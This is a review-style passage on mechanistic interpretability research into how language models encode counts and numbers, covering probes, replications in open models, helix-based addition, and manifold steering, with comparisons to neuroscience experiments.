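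Haiku seems to count the characters between earlier newlines much as it counts those in the current line, though with a partly different set of heads. It probably needs some different heads because the current token is itself a newline, and the head must attend to the one before it. The largest gap in the analysis is that it doesn't explain how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit on line width.

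Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model might estimate the line width from the longest line so far, or from an average that gives more weight to recent lines. The boundary heads could also help combine the lengths of earlier lines, since they can attend to more than one earlier newline. The first four lines of the wrapped Gettysburg Address have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters, so the longest gives the correct width of 40, while a simple average gives 37.5 and would make the model break some lines too early. Adding one unusually short line would increase the difference between the two estimates, because it would lower the average but leave the maximum unchanged.

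## Replications: does the counting result hold in other models and tasks?

Outside researchers can test the counting result only in models with public weights. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky did this in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026). They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and measured how often a model's top prediction at the end of a line contained a newline.

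| Models | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | 12 to 20% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 64% |
| Qwen3, 600 million parameters | 39% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and up | 61 to 68% |
| Gemma 3 | 64 to 75% |
| Gemma 2 | 71 to 78% |

Size alone doesn't explain these scores. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and reached 19.7 percent, while the Pythia model with 410 million reached 63.8 percent. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap mainly to training data. This is plausible because Pythia was trained on data that includes source code, e-mails and court rulings, which often have lines of fixed width, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages. But the two families also have different tokenizers and position encodings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Size does matter within the Pythia family, where accuracy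 nearly doubled between 160 and 410 million parameters. The scores cover only positions where a break was due, so they don't count breaks made too early.

Training on wrapped text can produce a counting code. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a single line width. An ordered representation of the character count emerged suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the directions that encode the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the representation formed.

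### The count in open models

Sinii and Balagansky trained linear probes to predict the character count at every layer of seven models. They also averaged the activations at each count and measured how much of the variation between these averages lay in three dimensions.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
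| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The best layer was never one of the first two, whereas Haiku's probe already had an R² of 0.985 after its second layer. This difference in timing is partly due to reporting, because Gurnee and colleagues gave the score after a particular early layer rather than at the layer where it peaked. The difference in precision is clearer. If all counts up to 149 are equally common, an R² of 0.87 means a typical error of about 16 characters, while Haiku's 0.985 means about 5.

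A linear probe may understate how accurate a model's own count is. Gemma 3 4B had a much lower probe score than Pythia 160M, yet every Gemma 3 model predicted line breaks far more accurately than Pythia 160M did, so the probe score is a poor guide to how well a model does the task.

Using only one line width also makes the results ambiguous. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, a token 62 characters into a line always has 88 characters remaining, so probing can't show which of the two a model represents. In Haiku, the representation of characters remaining appears about a third of the way through the model, so some of the later peaks in open models may partly reflect characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing line widths from 15 to 150 characters.

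The open models' curves also occupy fewer dimensions than Haiku's six. In Llama, the fourth to sixth dimensions together add less than one percentage point. This fits the theory of ringing, in which a coarser count needs fewer dimensions, because the probes found a coarser count.

A second group, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), obtained similar results for Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* and also tested whether the model uses the code. Their best probe was at the same layer, with an R² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. Three dimensions accounted for 96.8 percent of the variance in the averages, which formed a helix. Two of its coordinates rotated as the count increased, and the third rose almost steadily. Individual tokens were more scattered, and an ideal helix accounted for 69 percent of their variance in those coordinates.

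When Todd and colleagues ablated the three dimensions, Llama placed its line breaks much less accurately at every width they tested. Ablating three random dimensions had little or no effect. Even the intact model missed the correct position by an average of 13.5 characters across widths up to 300. When it had only one to three earlier lines to learn the width from, the average error was 32.9 characters.

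*Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), an unfinished draft from January 2026, announces a result "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic", but only placeholder text follows, so the draft provides no evidence against the Haiku result. The completed study a month later mainly supports the original, apart from the differences in layers and dimensions.

### Does the period of 155 belong to the model?

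To describe the helix, Sinii and Balagansky plotted each count's average activation on the first two principal components, measured its angle around the origin, and fitted a straight line to the angle against the count. The slope implied a period of 154.7 characters in Llama, 154.2 in Qwen3 8B and 155.1 in Gemma 2 9B. All three are suspiciously close to the line width of 150.

Principal component analysis can produce waves from data that do not oscillate. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these "phantom oscillations", which the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn analysed in 2023. They can arise whenever data change smoothly along a continuum such as time or space, and the lowest frequencies account for the most variance. Dyer and Kording warn in their commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that such methods optimise particular statistical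 features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

A simple example shows how this could affect the fitted period. Suppose the first two components are half a cycle and a full cycle of a cosine over 150 characters:

(cos(π*c*/150), cos(2π*c*/150))

where *c* is the count. These points form a U-shaped curve, and nothing in the plot goes round a full circle. But their angle around the origin still changes by 270 degrees, and a straight-line fit gives a period of about 170 characters with an R² of 0.99. The average steps that Sinii and Balagansky report imply a total turn of about 260 to 290 degrees in the real models, and their fits for the three stronger models had R² values of 0.93 to 0.98. A good fit with a period near 150 is therefore weak evidence of a built-in period.

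Repeating the analysis with 300-character lines would help show whether the oscillation is real. A code with a true period of 155 would complete almost two cycles, while the period of a phantom oscillation would roughly double. Todd and colleagues tested line breaking at widths up to 300, but they examined the curve only up to a count of 150. Whether or not the oscillation is real, the code in these experiments completes at most about one cycle per line, so it is unlike the code of a grid cell, which has many firing locations.

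### Features with a single peak

Sinii and Balagansky also looked for tuned features in public sparse autoencoders for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They ranked features by how much their average activation varied with the count. Many of the top features had hill-shaped tuning curves, including one in Llama that peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma 2 that peaked near 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features were spread across almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often left out their relation to the count.

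This is the part of the replication that most resembles place cells, but peaks across the range are not enough to establish that a model can use the count. GPT-2 rarely predicted a line break correctly, yet its features also had peaks across the range, although their tuning was less clean and favoured the ends of the line. Sparse autoencoders can also divide a smooth curve into overlapping ranges by themselves. And because there was only one line width, a feature that peaks at 62 characters could be responding to the 88 characters remaining.

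### Four other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar codes in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. Their four tasks involved how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. For each quantity, they averaged the residual stream at every value and multiplied the averages by each attention head's query weights. They then computed three scores:

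- twist = 1 − corr(*D*stream, *D*head), where *D*stream lists the distances between all pairs of averages in the residual stream and *D*head lists them after the query weights
- alignment = the share of variance along the first principal component after the query weights
- ordinality = |ρ|, where ρ is the rank correlation between the true values and their positions along that component

A high twist score means the head changes the relative distances between values, and a high ordinality score means the values stay in order along the main direction.

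| Quantity | Probe score on new data | Dimensions for 90% of variance | Highest twist in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53 to 57% | 1 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 |
| Table column | 98 to 100% | 1 | Not reported |
| Indentation | 94 to 95% | 1 to 3 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.80 |
| Table row | 75 to 82% | 1 to 4 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 | 4 to 5 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.72 |

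Bassi and Tomar regard the one-dimensional results for brackets and columns as replications of Haiku's curve, but the curve is one-dimensional in a different sense. A single number specifies a position on it, but it bends through six dimensions. The bracket and column averages have over 90 percent of their variance along one component, so they lie close to a straight line. In Haiku itself, Gurnee and colleagues found rippling curves for both the rows and columns of larger tables.

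The bracket result is the weaker of the two. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the average for depth 0 points in a different one. When data form two well-separated clusters, one component always captures most of the variance, so this line may mainly distinguish text inside brackets from text outside them. The probes were over 99 percent accurate on their training data but only 53 to 57 percent accurate on new data, where guessing would score about 9 percent, so they had largely learned shortcuts.

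Bassi and Tomar suggest that codes are simple when a model can compute the quantity from the current token alone, and they believe this is true of bracket depth and table column. But a model has to use earlier tokens to compute either one, because the three opening brackets in "(((" can be identical tokens at different depths, and the separators between table columns are identical too. The orderly arrangement that Bassi and Tomar found in the embedding layer probably reflects which tokens are common at each depth.

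For numbers, the averages had no clear order, and the features' tuning curves were erratic. This seems to conflict with the logarithmic geometry Cacioli found, but Cacioli placed selected numbers in a few fixed sentences, whereas Bassi and Tomar took numbers from web text and grouped them by powers of ten. Very large numbers are rare in web text, so some averages may have come from few examples. The result suggests that orderly number codes are harder to find in ordinary text, but doesn't rule them out.

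Qwen's heads had much higher twist scores than Gemma's for indentation and order of magnitude. The high-twist heads kept indentation levels in order, with ordinality scores of at least 0.77, but their ordinality scores for order of magnitude were at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar compare the indentation heads to the boundary heads in Haiku. However, Haiku's heads rotate one curve relative to another, and a pure rotation has a twist score of zero because it leaves all distances unchanged. The score measures distortion, not whether a head compares two quantities.

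They also did not find place-like features and strong twisting in the same model. They had sparse autoencoders only for the Gemma models, where twisting was weak. Up to 15 of the top 20 bracket features were selective, meaning their peak activation was more than three times their average. For indentation and table rows, fewer features were selective, and these mostly marked the value zero. They may detect the start of a structure, and some of them were active in several tasks.

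Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced three dimensions of a token's activation with those from a token with another value. For indentation in Gemma 2 9B, the probe's accuracy fell from 95 to 28 percent, while replacing random dimensions made almost no difference. They acknowledge in the paper that they did not test the model's output, although they write in their workshop abstract that the result "causally confirms" the role of these dimensions. The drop is unsurprising because they chose the dimensions in which the averages differ most, which a probe is likely to use.

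### Counting down in other tasks

There is better evidence that other models compare a count with a limit the way Haiku does. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences of a set length, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in one layer read the requested length from the prompt. One head's output was larger early in the sentence, another's grew in the middle, and the third's was largest at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly as the end approached.

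The same heads work when the model must infer the length, as it must for line width. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. When they replaced the activations at the first two strings' closing marks with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The model therefore stores each string's length at the closing mark, much as Haiku stores a line's width at the newline.

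The heads' keys for string length and their queries for current position lie on similar curves. A query matches a key best when the position equals the length, as in one of Haiku's boundary heads. All three heads share keys, so the differences in where they attend must come from their queries. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads active in DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles and tables drawn with text characters.

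These heads respond to the distance from an expected end, so they are more like boundary cells than place cells. They also suggest that whether a model reuses the mechanism depends on what the task requires. Bassi and Tomar found that no head ranked in the top 20 by twist score on all four of their tasks, but none of those tasks required the model to compare a running count with a target length.

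## Interventions: does the model use the number code that researchers decode?

Neural activity can predict a quantity without influencing behaviour. In the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys, neurons fire more strongly as the animal gathers evidence about which way a field of dots is moving, and experimenters can predict its choice from their activity. In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues silenced this area with a drug and found that the monkeys judged the motion about as well as before. Silencing the middle temporal area, whose neurons respond to the motion itself, made their judgements much worse. In 2022, however, Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found that silencing the lateral intraparietal area biased choices at first, but that monkeys compensated over time.

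A transformer can't relearn during a test because its weights are fixed, but other parts that carry the same information may still compensate. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) count a feature as a representation only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour and the model uses it in a way that explains its success at the task.

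### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict it wherever the word occurred. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table gives results for probes that identified parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018.

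| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have memorised almost everything. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

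Testing a probe on random labels is not enough for numbers. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) describes classifiers that scored at chance on random labels, yet similar classifiers could recover certain remainders from a Pythia model with random weights. An untrained network still passes on much of its input, which contains the digits. Researchers therefore also need to compare a probe's score with scores from an untrained network and from the input alone. Scores also depend on the choice of text. In Mistral 7B, Yuchi and colleagues' probe scores for magnitude were near-perfect on constructed prompts but fell to an R² of 0.51 on scientific papers.

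Even a quantity that passes all these checks may have little effect on the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could recover the number of open brackets, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probes used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by one.

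Further tests on the queries and keys suggested that the attention head uses the directions that the probes found. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may not use the count or may have another copy of it.

### Numbers on a helix

Addition allows a more detailed test, because researchers can compare the model's answer with the answer a proposed code predicts. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each represented as a single token. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent of these sums correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent.

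In GPT-J, the activations after the first layer had the usual Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Their first principal component also grew almost linearly from 0 to 99, then jumped at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate code. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the linear and periodic parts in one formula:

*h*(*a*) = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*ₖ), sin(2π*a*/*T*ₖ)]ᵀ

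Here *h*(*a*) is the residual stream at the token for *a*, and *C* is a matrix fitted by regression. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix. The researchers used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which all share one linear direction. They chose 100 partly because its Fourier component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Numbers from 0 to 99 cover only one cycle of that wave, so the fit alone can't show that the wave repeats.

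To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, *a*′ + *b*, and replaced the activation at *a*′ with the fitted vector for *a*. They then measured how much this raised the logit (score) of the answer to *a* + *b*. For comparison, they inserted the real activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear part, and a ninth-degree polynomial. The table gives the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J.

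| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

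For addition, the helix had 86 percent of the effect of the real activation. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. These results are strong evidence that the model adds using something close to the helix. But for multiplication, division and the equation, the principal components did better, so the activations must contain useful structure that the helix misses.

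### The Clock method

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, as in the networks trained on modular addition. On the circle with period 10, a number's angle is 36 degrees times its last digit. For 17 + 35, the angles are 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to one full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 52. They call this the Clock method and assign its steps to parts of GPT-J.

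| Step | Parts of GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Represent *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens | Embeddings and first layer |
| Copy both helices to the last token | 11 attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 |
| Build a helix for *a* + *b* | MLPs in layers 14 to 18, possibly helped by 4 heads in layers 15 to 18 |
| Turn that helix into an answer | MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and 5 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26 |

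Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84 percent of the effect of all the heads. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for *a* + *b* reproduced the effect of the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did.

The evidence extends to single neurons. With only 4,587 neurons (about 1 percent) working normally and the rest held at their average activation, GPT-J solved 80 percent of the test problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these 4,587 neurons as a combination of linear terms and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, using the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, GPT-J performed about 75 percent as well.

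However, the circles can't distinguish 25 from 125, which have the same position on every circle because all four periods divide 100. To work out that 67 + 58 is over 100, the model must use the linear part or something outside the helix.

GPT-J's addition errors fit a periodic code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were 10 too low and 28 percent were 10 too high. Failure to carry doesn't seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not associated with sums that require a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the final step, where the scores of the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. When the correct answer is 52, for example, 42 and 62 also get high scores.

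Noise may explain why the model doesn't simply add along a line. The best line through GPT-J's numbers had an R² of 0.997, but adding two numbers by their positions on it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time. That fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for each number and 2.2 for the sum of two, so rounding the sum to the nearest whole number would give the right answer only about 18 percent of the time.

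The largest gap in the account is the third step, where the MLPs build the helix for *a* + *b*. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix for *a* + *b* also fits less well in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use other methods too.

Newer models may depend less on waves. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identified a set of 22 directions late in Gemma 4 12B. Swapping two problems' activations along these directions swapped the answers 69 to 86 percent of the time. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered 23 percent of the effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

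### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division neuron by neuron in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and came to a different conclusion. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for accurate answers. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each raised the correct answer's score a little, and for 226 − 68 their combined effect favoured 158.

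They sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types like these. They think the model has learned a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules, rather than a general algorithm or a table of answers. When they silenced all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because each problem involves several types of neuron. When the model made mistakes, there were still enough neurons that matched the problem, but they supported the correct answer slightly less.

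The two accounts may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron that thresholds a wave with period 10 responds to certain last digits, while one that thresholds a slower wave responds to a range of answers. In population coding terms, the first has a periodic receptive field and the second a localized one, and the answer depends on their joint activity. GPT-J's errors of 10 don't distinguish between the two accounts, because they would also occur if the last-digit neurons worked and the range neurons failed.

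Researchers mainly disagree about whether one rule connects the neurons. To test this, they could rotate the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 by the angles that correspond to adding 1. If the model adds angles, the last digit of the answer should increase by 1 for any pair of numbers, with 9 becoming 0. If it learned separate rules, the effect would probably vary between pairs. The model may also combine the two methods. Beckmann and Queloz argue that general mechanisms coexist with heuristics in language models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock method may be one of several.

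### Steering along a curve

Steering shifts a model's activations to change its output. The usual method adds a multiple of one fixed vector, which moves the activations in a straight line. If the activations for a quantity lie on a curve, the line leaves the curve and passes through states that the model rarely produces.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, demonstrated this with Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model's average activations traced a curve as the mean rose from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100.

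To move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500, the standard method adds half the difference between the two end points:

*x*′ = *x* + ½(*x̄*₇₀₀ − *x̄*₃₀₀)

where *x̄*₃₀₀ and *x̄*₇₀₀ are the average activations for those means. As linear steering moved the output's mean to 500, it also made the distribution much too wide. When Sarfati and colleagues followed a smooth curve through the averages for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100. Checking only the mean would have missed the difference. An equal mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

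The five-dimensional curve used earlier to illustrate ringing shows how a straight line between two points can miss the values in between. On that curve, the vectors for 0, 72 and 144 degrees are perpendicular to one another. The midpoint of the straight line from 0 to 144 degrees should represent 72 degrees, but its cosine similarity is zero with the vector for 72 degrees and 0.71 with the vector at each end. A later layer would therefore detect 0 and 144 degrees but not 72.

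*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports a similar result in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Steering along the curve moved the model's probabilities through the intermediate values in order, while linear steering made them jump between distant values. On average, linear steering took the outputs 2.6 to 3 times as far from the model's normal ones as steering along the curve did. This is only modest evidence that the shape of the curve matters, because activations close to real ones should produce fairly normal outputs anyway.

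A test in the opposite direction is more persuasive. The researchers chose a smooth path through the model's normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The search was limited to the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most, which somewhat favored a match.

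### Why moving one tuned feature is different

When sparse autoencoder features tile a curve, moving along it requires lowering some features and raising others. Changing a character count from 40 to 60, for example, means lowering the features active around 40 and raising those active around 60. Changing only one feature moves the representation off the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is why steering with single features is often unreliable.

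The problem is worse over longer distances. On the five-dimensional curve, adding equal amounts of the directions for 0 and 36 degrees gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the direction for 18 degrees, but doing the same for 0 and 144 degrees gives two separate peaks. Because the transformer rescales the residual stream, a very large increase also makes everything else in the stream relatively weaker. When Anthropic fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the replies described the model as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but such an extreme state reveals little about how the model normally uses the feature.

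### Stimulating and silencing neurons

Physiologists have met the same problem, because electrically stimulating neurons adds a second hill of activity to the one that the stimulus produces, much as raising one feature does in a model. In 1990 Daniel Salzman and colleagues stimulated small groups of neurons in the middle temporal area of monkeys that were judging the direction of moving dots. The monkeys' choices shifted towards the direction that those neurons respond to most strongly. In 2002 James Nichols and William Newsome ran a similar experiment in which monkeys could report any direction. The reports usually fell between the dots' direction and the stimulated neurons' direction when the two were fairly close, but were closer to one or the other when they were far apart.

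Silencing neurons can reveal how the brain combines a population's activity. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, contains a map of eye movements in which each neuron prefers a particular direction and distance. In 1988 Choongkil Lee and colleagues temporarily silenced a small patch of this map. Eye movements to the patch's preferred target still landed in the right place, but movements to nearby targets landed too far from the preferred target. The brain would produce this pattern if it averaged the preferred movements of all the active neurons.

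The earlier example of Gaussian units with a width of 10 and a spacing of 5 shows why this result is informative. Suppose an experimenter silences the unit that prefers 40. An activity-weighted average divides by the total remaining activity, but the fixed weighted sum given by a single direction does not.

| True value | Activity-weighted average | Fixed weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.6 | 25.2 |
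| 40 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| 50 | 51.4 | 45.2 |

With the average, the estimate is correct at 40, and estimates on either side shift away from 40. With the fixed sum, the error is largest at 40 and all the errors have the same sign.

### Testing whether later layers read the whole population

Most interventions on language models can't show whether the model uses the whole code or only part of it. Substituting all six dimensions of Haiku's character count changed its line breaks, but the same would have happened if later layers used only one of the six. Cacioli's shift along a single magnitude direction worked best in an early layer. It shows that the direction has some influence, but not whether the model also uses the rest of the code.

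A more informative experiment would separately change two parts of the space that contains the curve. Researchers would first replace only the component along the probe's direction with its value for another number, then replace everything in the space except that component. If later layers use only the probe's direction, the first change should be enough to alter the answer and the second should do little. If they use the whole population, the second change should also have a large effect. Both changes move the activation off the curve, so researchers would need to compare them with random changes of the same size and repeat the experiment at several layers.

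Measuring only the next digit can also wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use certain directions. Juan and colleagues divided their 22 directions in Gemma into 9 that the output layer reads to choose the next digit and 13 that it can't read. Swapping the number encoded in those 13 had little effect on the digit the model was writing. But when the two answers shared a first digit, the swap changed the second digit to match the other answer 77.6 percent of the time.

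The directions can also depend on whether the model gets the problem as text or as an image. Juan and colleagues learned directions from one format and reused them for the same operation in the other, which recovered 53 percent of the effect on average. After one rotation and a change of scale, recovery rose to 91 percent. The relations between numbers were therefore much the same in both formats, as Hu and colleagues found across tasks.

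Silencing tuned neurons would be the closest equivalent of the colliculus experiment. Nikankin and colleagues showed that silencing one type of arithmetic neuron most impairs the model's performance on the problems that type applies to, but they did not report whether the wrong answers shifted away from the silenced range. The neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with bell-shaped tuning to numbers would be good candidates for this test. If later layers average over the population, silencing the neurons that peak near 18 should make the model treat 14 as slightly smaller and 22 as slightly larger, while leaving 18 almost unchanged.
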